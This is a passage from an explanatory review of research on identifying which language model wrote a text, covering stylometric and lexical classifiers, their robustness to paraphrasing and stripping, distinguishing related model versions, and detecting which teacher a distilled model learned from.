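| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Chance level | 20 | 25 | 25 |

### Words, word order and letters

Shuffling the words of an answer destroys its grammar and argument but preserves which words occur and how often. From this information alone, the classifier identified the chat model 88.9% of the time, so word choice is enough to identify the model in most cases.

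Word order helps identify the model. Shuffling the words more than doubled the classifier's error rate, from 4.9% to 11.1%. The classifier still does well on shuffled text, so Sun and colleagues are right to call word order inessential in that sense.

Shuffling the letters leaves only letter frequencies and some information about the text's length. The five models use letters at almost identical rates. Accuracy fell to 39.1%, still nearly twice the chance level, and differences in length may explain part of the accuracy above chance.

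Some very common words help identify a model. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models, perhaps because its plain lists and short statements need fewer articles and conjunctions. Mosteller and Wallace used the same kind of word to distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

Sun and colleagues also found that two answers to the same prompt share more wording when the same model wrote both. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the overlap in single words averaged 0.660 for two answers by the same model and 0.499 for answers by different models. When they counted only words that appear in the same order, the averages were 0.414 and 0.256.

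### Openings and stock phrases

A single token, the first one in the answer, was enough for about 50% accuracy among the chat models and among the instruction-tuned ones. This seems surprising, since most answers could begin with an ordinary word such as "the". With $k$ equally frequent models, the best possible accuracy from the first word $w$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{w}\max_{j} P(w \mid j)$$

where $P(w \mid j)$ is the share of model $j$'s answers that begin with $w$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A opens 40% of its answers with "Certainly" and 60% with "The", while model B opens 30% with "Here" and 70% with "The". The best rule is to answer A for "Certainly" and B for the other two words. It is right in $\frac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.30 + 0.70) = 70\%$ of cases, even though most answers by both models start with the same word. A few habitual openings go a long way.

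The base models had no such openings. Their most frequent first words were "the", "and", "of", "to" and "in", and these words overlapped heavily between models. Habitual openings seem to come from the later training that teaches a model to answer requests.

Sun and colleagues looked for characteristic phrases across whole answers by sorting the weights of their n-gram classifier. The list for ChatGPT included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and the list for Claude included "here", "according to" and "based on". ChatGPT used phrases that accept the request ("Certainly!") or introduce what follows ("Below is"), while Claude often used phrases that refer back to the prompt ("According to the text"). Among the small open models, Llama introduced examples with "including" and "such as", and Gemma addressed the user with "let me" and "know if". Few of these phrases are related to the subject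 of the question, so they can recur in answers on almost any topic.

Sun and colleagues collected the chat answers between November 2024 and February 2025 from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these are habits of old models. Opening with "Certainly!" is now poor evidence that a current GPT model wrote a text.

People also find it hard to identify a model from such habits by eye. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier has the advantage of weighing thousands of small differences at once.

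The opening of an answer helps identify the model but isn't essential. Modarres and colleagues worked with eight model families, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. They cut 15 words from each end of every answer longer than 50 words, which removed any "Certainly!" and any closing offer of further help. With all their features combined, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.1%.

### Layout and punctuation

Chat models usually format their answers in markdown, a notation in which asterisks make text bold and number signs mark headings. To test formatting alone, Sun and colleagues kept six elements (bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks) and replaced all other text with "xxx".

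Many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings. ChatGPT put key points in bold and often added a title. Google's Gemini and its open Gemma models used more italics than the other chat models, which suggests that a laboratory's models can share a formatting habit. Base models mostly write plain text, and formatting alone identified them only 38.5% of the time.

Formatting partly reflects content. A skeleton with six numbered items comes from an answer that made six points, so a classifier that sees only the skeleton can still detect the number of points.

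When Sun and colleagues told the four instruction-tuned models to write plain text without lists, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting answers to one paragraph and 100 words instead lowered it to 93.0%. The classifier could still tell the models apart under either instruction, but the plain-text instruction lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 2.5 points when the formatting was deleted afterwards. The drop may be larger because the instruction also changes what the models say, leaving less content from which to identify them. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT for alternatives to Brie in a recipe. The ordinary answer lists five cheeses with a description of each, while the plain-text answer names two cheeses in two sentences.

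Ko and colleagues' benchmark is stronger evidence that layout is unnecessary, because several classifiers exceeded 99% on its short texts without titles or lists.

Telling a model to avoid markdown affects its punctuation less than its use of lists. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid markdown. The instruction removed headings, bullets and bold text from every model's essays, except for a few remnants in Claude Haiku 3.5's, but em dashes often remained. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words without the instruction and 9.1 with it, while Meta's Llama models used none in either case.

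A difference this large makes the em dash alone quite informative. At 9.1 per thousand words, a 500-word essay by GPT-4.1 would contain between four and five em dashes on average. If they fell at random, only about 1% of its essays would have none, compared with all of Llama's. Llama would then be nearly a hundred times as likely as GPT-4.1 to produce an essay without em dashes, and an essay with them would almost rule Llama out. The real odds are less extreme because Freeburg had only ten essays per model in each condition, and because models vary their punctuation with the subject. Anyone can also remove this evidence within seconds by replacing every dash in a text.

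Freeburg explains the em dash as a remnant of markdown. In this account, models learn from text full of hyphens and rules that separate units, and the em dash is the only such mark that also belongs in prose. The experiment doesn't really test this explanation. Models could also have learned em dashes from books and journalism, where they are common. In eight published essays that Freeburg measured, the rate averaged 3.2 per thousand words and reached 17.1 in one.

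There is somewhat better evidence that later training sets the rate of em dashes. The base version of a small Llama model used 0.49 em dashes per thousand words, and its instruction-tuned version used none. Freeburg also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of the dash after users complained. A company can therefore deliberately remove a well-known feature of its model's writing, and a classifier that depends on that feature will then need new training texts.

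### Comparing four groups of features

Modarres and colleagues' October 2026 study allows a more systematic comparison. It uses newer models than Sun and colleagues' study, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 2026 version of DeepSeek, and it divides the features into four groups:

- Behavioural features are 25 simple counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition, such as the number of headings or commas.
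- Stylometric features include vocabulary diversity, word length, the share of function words, and patterns in the parts of speech.
- Lexical features are the TF-IDF scores of words, two-word phrases and short character sequences.
- Semantic features are the numbers in an embedding of the answer.

The researchers then altered the answers in steps. They cut words from both ends, removed the formatting, and finally removed capitals, punctuation and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either a third of the sentences or the whole answer, and then stripped the paraphrases in the same way. They recomputed the features for every version. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression in percent.

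| Version of the answer | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Ends cut | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Ends cut, no formatting | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Ends cut, no formatting, capitals or punctuation | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| One third paraphrased | 50.9 | 58.2 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 77.9 |
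| Fully paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

Lexical features do best in every row except those where the combination beats them. They also weaken least when the researchers strip the text. By the end, their margin above chance has fallen by 18%, compared with 67% for behavioural features.

Lexical features survive stripping mainly because of how the researchers define the features. Behavioural features count things like commas, headings and paragraphs, which a program can't do once the punctuation and line breaks are gone. It can then measure little besides the length of the answer and how often phrases repeat. Lexical features already ignore capitals, and they lose only the few words at each end and the character sequences that contain punctuation. Their survival therefore doesn't mean that word choice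 is a deeper part of a model's style than layout.

Paraphrasing is a harder test for lexical features because it changes the words themselves. They lose 12 points, about as many as from stripping, while behavioural features lose only four.

Stripping alone lowers the score by 14.4 points and full paraphrasing alone lowers it by 9.6, a total of 24.0. The combined column shows a loss of 25.5 when both are done. The separate losses nearly add up to the combined loss in this experiment, so layout and wording seem to supply mostly separate information. If they were substitutes for each other, the combined loss would have been much larger than the sum. Sun and colleagues' chat models gave the opposite impression, with a loss of only two points when formatting and punctuation were removed. Their classifier scored close to 100% and had about fifteen times as many training texts per model, so it could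 lose a whole group of clues and still have enough.

After stripping, the lexical features alone do slightly better than all four groups together, probably because weak features add more noise than information when there are so few training texts per model. On the original answers, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised behavioural features from 52.4% to 59.9% and stylometric features from 60.7% to 66.8%, but changed the other columns by about two points at most.

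### What survives a paraphrase

Both studies found that a classifier can still identify the source after another model has reworded the text. Sun and colleagues concluded that meaning matters more than exact word choice. Carnegie Mellon University's article describes the models' styles as "deeply embedded" because they persist when text is scrambled, rephrased, translated or summarized.

A paraphrase, though, usually keeps the length and layout of the original as well as its meaning. Modarres and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to preserve the tone and the broad organisation into paragraphs and lists, and to aim for 85% to 115% of the original length. That is why behavioural features, which don't measure meaning, still gave 48.1% accuracy on full paraphrases. Sun and colleagues asked only for the same meaning, but they didn't strip the formatting from the paraphrases. A classifier given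 only formatting had identified 73.1% of the originals, so formatting may account for much of the 91.4% accuracy on the paraphrases.

Paraphrasing also leaves some of the wording intact. Names, numbers and technical terms have few synonyms, and GPT-4o mini's paraphrases need not replace every ordinary word. Lexical features gave 68.2% on Modarres and colleagues' full paraphrases and 53.9% after stripping.

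Shan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model leaves much of a text's style alone when it edits. They had three models edit 1,000 human documents with 31 different instructions, from correcting the grammar to paraphrasing. Measures of style could distinguish the edited texts from texts that a model had written from scratch, but were much worse at telling them from purely human ones. A model may also preserve much of the style when it rewrites another model's answer, although Shan and colleagues tested only human originals, and many of their edits were lighter than a full paraphrase.

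Sun and colleagues still reached 91.8% accuracy after translating the texts into Chinese, which removes almost every English word. Their classifier may have relied on meaning, but it may also have relied on habits of wording, which can survive translation. A translator turns "Certainly!" into its Chinese equivalent and "According to the text" into another fixed phrase. Translation also preserves the lists, the length and the order of the points.

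The one-paragraph summary is the most useful of the three rewritings for this question because it removes the lists, most of the differences in length, and most of the original phrasing. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, which is still nearly three times the chance level. The remaining accuracy must come largely from the content of each model's answers, such as Grok's remarks on hybrids of polar bears and grizzlies in the example from the beginning. A few other clues may remain, since a longer answer may produce a longer summary.

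Other results from Modarres and colleagues also suggest that a model's choice of content helps identify it. They trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained five kinds of task. It correctly identified the model for 95.3% of the answers that argued a case or gave advice and 87.8% of the stories, but only 35.9% of the rewrites of a given passage and 39.4% of the texts that combined four given notes. Rewriting and combining leave the model less choice of content. They also leave it less freedom in wording, and the training prompts may have contained few such tasks, so the drop in accuracy can't measure the effect of content alone.

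The "semantic" features don't isolate meaning either. Removing capitals, punctuation and formatting doesn't change what an answer says, yet it lowered the accuracy of the embeddings from 60.8% to 50.9%. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings also reflect wording, style and structure.

Models differ in what they say, and a classifier can use those differences. But 91.4% after paraphrasing is far too high an estimate of how much they contribute. The summaries give a better estimate, as does the 55.9% that Modarres and colleagues report among eight families after paraphrasing and stripping, although some wording survives there too. Calling this information "semantic" is slightly misleading, because two models can agree completely and still differ in which examples they give and which point they put first.

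### Habits reported for current models

Lists of phrases from 2024 don't help much in identifying today's models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, describe more recent habits. They had 34 models from 11 laboratories write 2,542 short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. Then they asked several leading models to identify the model that wrote each text and to list the features that pointed to the answer, with a quotation for each.

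Three of these detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, recognised texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost every time. The researchers pooled the detectors' explanations into a profile of each laboratory. The published summary includes a feature only if a detector cited it for at least a quarter of the laboratory's texts of one kind. The detector also had to cite it more often than for any other laboratory, by at least 15 percentage points and a factor of at least 1.5. The next table lists some of the features that Opus 5.5 or Argon cited.

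| | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Aphorisms, clipped dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Recurring motifs, quiet endings that recall the opening | Stacked adjectives, dense sensory detail, italics for thoughts |
| News | Hedged claims, open mention of gaps in the evidence, few invented specifics | Reactions from several sides, polished quotations, a quotation at the end | Invented people with common default names, intensifiers |
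| Opinion pieces | Aphorisms, careful separation of similar ideas | Accurate real-world detail, fair treatment of the other side | Intensifiers, stock idioms and clichés |
| Punctuation | No serial comma | Spaces around dashes | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

The serial comma is the one before "and" in a list such as "red, white, and blue". Like the other punctuation habits, it is easy to check but easy to erase. A newspaper may add the comma to follow its house style, and a word processor may turn every straight quotation mark into a curly one. Fable 5.2 and Argon cited punctuation in their explanations more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 did, even though the detectors had similar success.

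Several of the habits concern content, such as Gemini's default names for invented people. These names may help explain why classifiers do so well on benchmarks like Ko and colleagues', where the models had to make up every name. Other habits concern endings, which Modarres and colleagues also found especially informative. When they gave a classifier only 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer, it reached about 27% with the last 50 words and about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle.

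Some models from other laboratories share these habits. The detectors found Claude's dry wit in texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits in Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Relying on a habit from the table can therefore lead to attributing a text to the wrong laboratory.

The profiles differ from what Sun and colleagues found for the models of 2024. They had also shown language models pairs of unlabeled answers and asked them to describe the differences. Four different models, each acting as the judge, gave largely the same description, in which ChatGPT's answers were detailed, descriptive and heavily formatted and Claude's were brief and plain. In Desai and colleagues' profiles, GPT writes the clipped dialogue and Claude writes the opinion pieces dense with detail. The models have probably changed, but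 so has the kind of text, from chat answers to stories and journalism.

Unlike the removal experiments, all of these descriptions rely on the detectors' explanations of their own guesses. A model may recognise Claude's style by some means it can't report and then list features that sound plausible. A habit is more likely to be real when all three detectors list it, but they could still be wrong about how much it influenced their guesses.

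An experiment in the same paper, on telling human from machine writing, shows that the reasons a model gives may not be what decides its answer. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text meant it must predate language models. The researchers then took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on who wrote the prose for four of them, the same number as when it judged the unaltered documents a second time, so changing the dates had no measurable effect. The explanations alone also can't show whether GPT's missing comma affects the detectors' answers, which would have to be tested by restoring the commas and running the detectors again.

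## Telling closely related models apart

A classifier told five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy, but the models came from five different companies. An investigator may need to know, for example, which size or release of one company's model wrote a text. Accuracy falls as the candidate models share more of their training.

### Sizes and versions within a family

Sun and colleagues repeated their test on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. The classifier was 59.8% accurate, compared with 96.3% for four models from different families. Chance is 25% in both tests. When the classifier compared two sizes at a time, the 14- and 32-billion versions were the hardest to tell apart (63.1%) and the 14- and 72-billion versions the easiest (85.5%). A bigger gap in size doesn't always make models easier to tell apart, since accuracy was slightly lower for the smallest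 and largest models (83.4%) than for the two largest (84.8%).

Modarres and colleagues compared 15 pairs of related models, using all four of their feature groups together. The table shows the results for some of these pairs. Chance is 50%.

| Models compared | Main difference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | Size | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | Size | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Version | 66.4 |
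| DeepSeek V4 Flash, two releases | Version | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Price tier | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Generation | 72.1 |
| Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B | Size | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Price tier | 79.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Price tier and version | 82.9 |
| Mistral Small, January 2025, and Mistral Small 3.2 | Version | 94.4 |

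Each figure is based on about 1,600 texts, so the sampling error is just over one percentage point, and small differences between rows mean little. The two Mistral models are the same size and have nearly the same name, but they were easier to separate than any other pair. A new round of training can evidently change a model's style a great deal or hardly at all, and you can't tell which from the version number.

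These figures are probably lower than a larger study would find, because there were only about 640 training texts per model. They also depend on unaltered text. After paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy on the six Llama pairs fell to between 54.7% and 59.9%.

A classifier that is right 61% of the time is nearly useless for a single text, but useful when an investigator has many texts and knows that one model wrote them all. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 101 texts would identify the right Llama 3.1 model about 99% of the time.

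### Small changes to one model

Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with 96.8% accuracy. Although the two versions have the same size, architecture and pretraining, they were much easier to tell apart than any two sizes of the instruction-tuned model. This must be partly because a base model continues the text it is given, while an instruction-tuned model answers it.

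Sampling settings, by contrast, leave almost no trace. Sun and colleagues' classifier did no better than chance (50.0%) at telling plain random sampling from sampling among only the most likely tokens. They also tried five sampling temperatures, from 0, at which the model always takes its most probable token, to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The classifier identified the right temperature for 37.9% of texts, which Sun and colleagues call marginal, although it is nearly twice the 20% expected by chance.

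Modarres and colleagues changed a model's weights by small, known amounts. They took a LoRA correction $\Delta W$, also called an adapter, and multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

One study trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 solved maths problems, then gave the models the same open-ended prompts as in its other experiments. Although the training covered only maths, it changed how the models wrote about other things. The stronger the adapter, the more easily a classifier could tell the adapted model from the original. A classifier using word and character counts averaged 60.2% accuracy for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen across all strengths. Its accuracy at telling one strength from the next was only 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen.

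A model's style can therefore change a lot through steps that are each too small to detect. If a company often updates a model under the same name, a classifier may never detect a new version, even as the texts it was trained on slowly go out of date.

### How style passes through training data

Sun and colleagues found in two training experiments that much of a model's style comes from the answers it was trained on. Two base models became hard to tell apart after they were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues. In the other experiment, training two copies of one base model on answers from different models made the copies easy to distinguish.

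The usual training objective explains why a student picks up its teacher's habits. Suppose the teacher opens a share $q$ of its answers with "Certainly", and the student gives that opening the probability $p$. The student's average loss on this choice is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $p = q$. If the teacher writes "Certainly" 40% of the time, the loss is lowest when the student does so 40% of the time. The loss counts this word like any other, so the student learns the habit whether or not it improves the answer. In practice the match is incomplete, because training stops early, a small student can't reproduce all of the teacher's behavior, and other training data changes the student's habits.

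When the teachers were different models, Llama and Gemma, classifiers could tell the teachers' answers apart 99.9% of the time and their students' answers 98.9% of the time. But the classifier for the students was trained on the students' own texts, so its accuracy shows that the students differ from each other, not that each one resembles its teacher. Testing for that resemblance requires training a classifier on the teachers' answers and applying it to the students' answers.

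### Naming the teacher

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) distinguishes between deciding whether a model learned from a particular teacher and choosing the most likely teacher from a list. Choosing from a list always produces a name, even for a model that had no teacher.

Ko and colleagues tried the choice from a list with ATLAS, their method that trains one imitator per model family. They trained imitators for GPT, Claude and Gemini only, then collected texts from six public models whose makers state which teacher they used. For each text they took the average log-probability per token under imitator $k$, written $s_k$, and subtracted $s_0$, the average under the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on which the imitators are built. Some imitators may fit chatbot text in general better than others. To correct for this, they standardised the difference with its mean $\mu_k$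 and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ on texts by Mistral and Llama, which belong to none of the three families:

$$z_k = \frac{(s_k - s_0) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The method attributes each text to the family with the highest $z_k$. Ko and colleagues also report a rejection rate, the share of texts for which no imitator does better than the unmodified Qwen model. The table gives the results in percent.

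| Stated teacher | Student's base model | Attributed to the teacher's family | Runner-up | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Qwen3-8B | 93.6 | Claude, 5.3 | 10.6 |
| GPT | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | Claude, 11.9 | 30.2 |
| Claude | Qwen3.5-27B | 92.9 | GPT, 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude | Qwen3.5-4B | 76.4 | GPT, 23.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.0 | GPT, 13.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | GPT, 30.6 | 1.5 |

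ATLAS matched all six students to the right family, which random guessing would do about once in 729 attempts. The most convincing comparison is between the two students built on Qwen3-8B. They started from the same weights but had teachers from different families, and ATLAS matched each to its teacher's family, so the base model can't explain the difference.

All six are fairly simple cases, in which someone took a finished open model and trained it on one teacher's answers. A company would usually mix many sources and train further afterwards. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examines how much of the teacher's style survives such further training. Its method, SCOUT, compares the student's current outputs with those of candidate teachers and needs no trained classifier. The test models came from students of DeepSeek-R1 that various groups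 had trained further on new examples, on preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning. SCOUT still picked the documented teacher every time, so later training does not necessarily erase the teacher's style.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) also uses the student model from before distillation as evidence. This helps because a base model may already resemble one teacher more than another. The experiments covered 24 students trained on maths answers from three teachers, but excluded five that ended up worse than their base models. The method detected the right teacher's influence at a statistically significant level in all 19 remaining students. The paper also warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another, which makes the right answer hard to establish outside a controlled experiment.

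### Why a student is not a copy

Modarres and colleagues found that a classifier can usually tell a student model from its teacher. With all features combined, accuracy was 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, 77.9% for the 27- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo and its student Minitron 8B. The first two figures are similar to the accuracy in telling apart different sizes or versions within a model family.

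This is compatible with ATLAS, which recognises students because they write like their teachers. ATLAS only measures which of three families a student's text is closest to, and a student can be closest to its teacher without being identical to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose there are 30 independent writing habits, and each appears in 60% of the teacher's texts, 50% of the student's and 20% of an unrelated model's. An average text then shows 18 of the habits if the teacher wrote it, 15 if the student did, and 6 if the unrelated model did. A classifier trained only on texts by the teacher and the unrelated model should name the teacher whenever it finds 12 or more habits, so it would attribute 90% of the student's texts to the teacher. A second classifier, trained on texts by the teacher and the student, should draw its line between 16 and 17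 habits, and would tell the two models apart correctly about 71% of the time.

The result for the Mistral pair probably has a cruder explanation. Simple counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition separated the two models 99.3% of the time. They still did so 98.4% of the time after the researchers stripped out formatting and punctuation, which left little to count except length and repetition. Accuracy fell to 73.1% when GPT-4o mini paraphrased the answers at about the same length. A student that often repeats itself would produce this pattern, because paraphrasers tend to remove repetition. If so, the 99.6% reflects a defect in one model's output more than a difference in style, and is weak evidence about students in general.

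### Which deployed models resemble which

Ko and colleagues then applied the three imitators to models whose makers have not named any teacher. They present the results only as evidence of resemblance. The table shows some of these results as percentages, with two older models at the bottom for comparison.

| Model | Maker | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 0.4 |
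| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | MiniMax | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Grok-4.7 | xAI | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Falcon3-7B | TII | 40.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
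| Granite-3.0-8B | IBM | 37.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 74.6 |

Several of these shares are as lopsided as those of student models whose teachers are known. The shares also change sharply between releases. MiniMax's model went from almost entirely Claude-like to more GPT-like than Claude-like, and DeepSeek's went from an even mixture to GPT-like.

Desai and colleagues found similar confusions when they asked leading language models to name the source of a text without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

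### From resemblance to distillation

The experiments with known students partly support reading these results as a list of which models were distilled from which. They show that training on a teacher's answers produces this kind of resemblance, and that the resemblance is strong enough to identify the teacher.

Some of the results match public accusations of distillation. Desai and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba distilled Claude, a US government advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and testimony by Elon Musk that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba and MiniMax are accused of distilling both Claude and GPT, so a resemblance to either would have seemed to confirm a report. DeepSeek's newest model in Ko and colleagues' test resembles GPT, although Anthropic accused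 the company of distilling Claude. Only Moonshot, Zhipu and xAI were accused of distilling a single model family and had models whose texts resembled that family's.

Models can come to resemble each other through public training data, without any company secretly querying a rival's model. The web now contains a lot of text by ChatGPT and Claude, so a developer who trains on web pages will train on some of it. There are also public collections of chatbot answers. Sun and colleagues took the ChatGPT dialogues in their experiment from one of these, UltraChat, which a developer can use without an OpenAI account. Training on these dialogues was enough to make Llama and Gemma hard to tell apart.

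Models may also grow alike because their makers want similar things from them. If several companies reward careful, dense and well-organised answers, their models may converge without learning from each other. ATLAS's mistakes show signs of this. When Ko and colleagues tested its five-family version on newer releases than it had trained on, it attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts to Claude, which few people would take as evidence that Google distilled Claude. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern among the models of 2024. When they left Claude, Grok or Gemini out of their classifier's training, it attributed most of the missing model's answers to ChatGPT.

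Similarity between two models' writing also doesn't show which one learned from the other. In the same experiment, Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the classifier's training, and the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a large amount of machine-written text. ChatGPT can't have learned from Phi-4, which came out later. An investigator needs release dates or other evidence to decide which of two similar models came first, and both may have learned from a third model.

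The other difficulty is that a classifier with a short list of candidates must choose one even if the real author isn't on it. ATLAS could answer only Claude, GPT or Gemini, so it had to assign Kimi K2.6 to the closest of the three, which was Claude. Fable 5.2, which could name any model, attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 evidently has a recognisable style of its own, even though it is closer to Claude than to GPT or Gemini. A language model without a list can also default to a well-known name. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered Anthropic.

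Ko and colleagues use a rejection rate to catch forced choices, where a model is matched to one of the three families even though it writes like none of them. For such a model, the imitators should have no advantage over the unmodified Qwen model, and most of its texts should be rejected. The check worked for Falcon3 and Granite, which have no reported link to the three families. The twelve deployed models they tested pass it easily, with at most 1.5% of any model's texts rejected.

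It is a weak standard, though, because a low rejection rate means only that at least one imitator predicts a model's texts better than Qwen2.5-7B does, which may be true of almost any recent chat model. Only 0.4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's texts were rejected, even though they split among the three families with none clearly ahead. The Llama student that did learn from GPT had 30.2% rejected. Falcon3 and Granite are also small models from 2024, so they may differ from the rest in age and size as much as in ancestry. A better control would be a large model from 2026 whose makers could show that it had no chatbot text in its training, but such a model may not exist.

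The strength of the texts' resemblance to a single family and the particular traits they share are more informative than the rejection rate. Desai and colleagues checked whether their detectors had cited features typical of Claude or had merely named a familiar laboratory. For most of the open-model texts they attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few such features, which suggests that Claude was a fallback answer. Texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. The detectors Opus 5.5 and Argon had attributed about nine in ten texts by the earlier Kimi K2 to Claude, but they found far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts.

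Desai and colleagues also ran a stylometric analysis that did not depend on the detectors. It showed the same shifts toward Claude and GPT, even after they removed the information-dense style that recent models share. Convergence on that style therefore can't explain the whole resemblance, although the models may have converged in other ways.

For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the most plausible explanation is that their training data included a substantial amount of Claude's writing. The texts aren't enough to determine whether that writing came from Claude's paid service, a public collection or another model that had learned from Claude, and whether anyone broke a contract depends on the source. The case is weaker for Qwen, MiniMax and DeepSeek, because the reports are consistent with more than one teacher or point to one other than Claude. Comparing each model with its own version from just before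 the suspected training, as *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* does, would be a much better test, but companies rarely publish that version. The nearest substitute is to compare successive releases. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, 77% of K2.6's and none of K3's.

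## Accuracy on new topics, new versions, other languages and short texts

When a classifier scores 97% or 99%, the test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts. Researchers send similar prompts to the same model versions, in one language and through the same software, and set aside some of the answers for testing. The texts an investigator needs to identify rarely match the training texts so closely. For example, a suspicious product review may come from a model released last month, on a subject that no training prompt covered. This mismatch between training and test texts is called distribution shift.

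Suppose a classifier is trained on texts in which GPT's writing differs from Claude's in sentence length and in GPT's use of a stock phrase. Suppose also that the next release of GPT keeps the sentence length but drops the phrase. Either clue might be enough for a near-perfect score on held-out texts from the same collection, so that score can't show which one the classifier relies on.

Ko and colleagues trained OTBDetector, one of the contrastive methods described earlier, three times on the same texts, changing only the random seed. All three copies scored between 99.4% and 99.6% on held-out texts. When both the subjects and the model versions were new, they scored 65.0%, 64.6% and 60.9%. The copy that scored 60.9% had scored highest on the held-out texts.

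### New subjects and new versions

MAABench, the benchmark that Ko and colleagues published in October 2026, measures such losses directly. It covers six kinds of text and five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), with four versions of each family. The training texts are news articles, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, all generated by the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Patent abstracts, questions for an online forum and texts from the three newer versions of each family appear only in the tests. The newest versions include Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

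The table gives the accuracy of several methods in percent, where chance is 20%. DA-MTL, the only method not described earlier, also fine-tunes an embedding model.

| Method | Familiar subjects and versions | New subjects | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniffer | 76.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| DeTeCtive | 99.5 | 94.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| OTBDetector | 99.5 | 94.9 | 70.2 | 63.5 |
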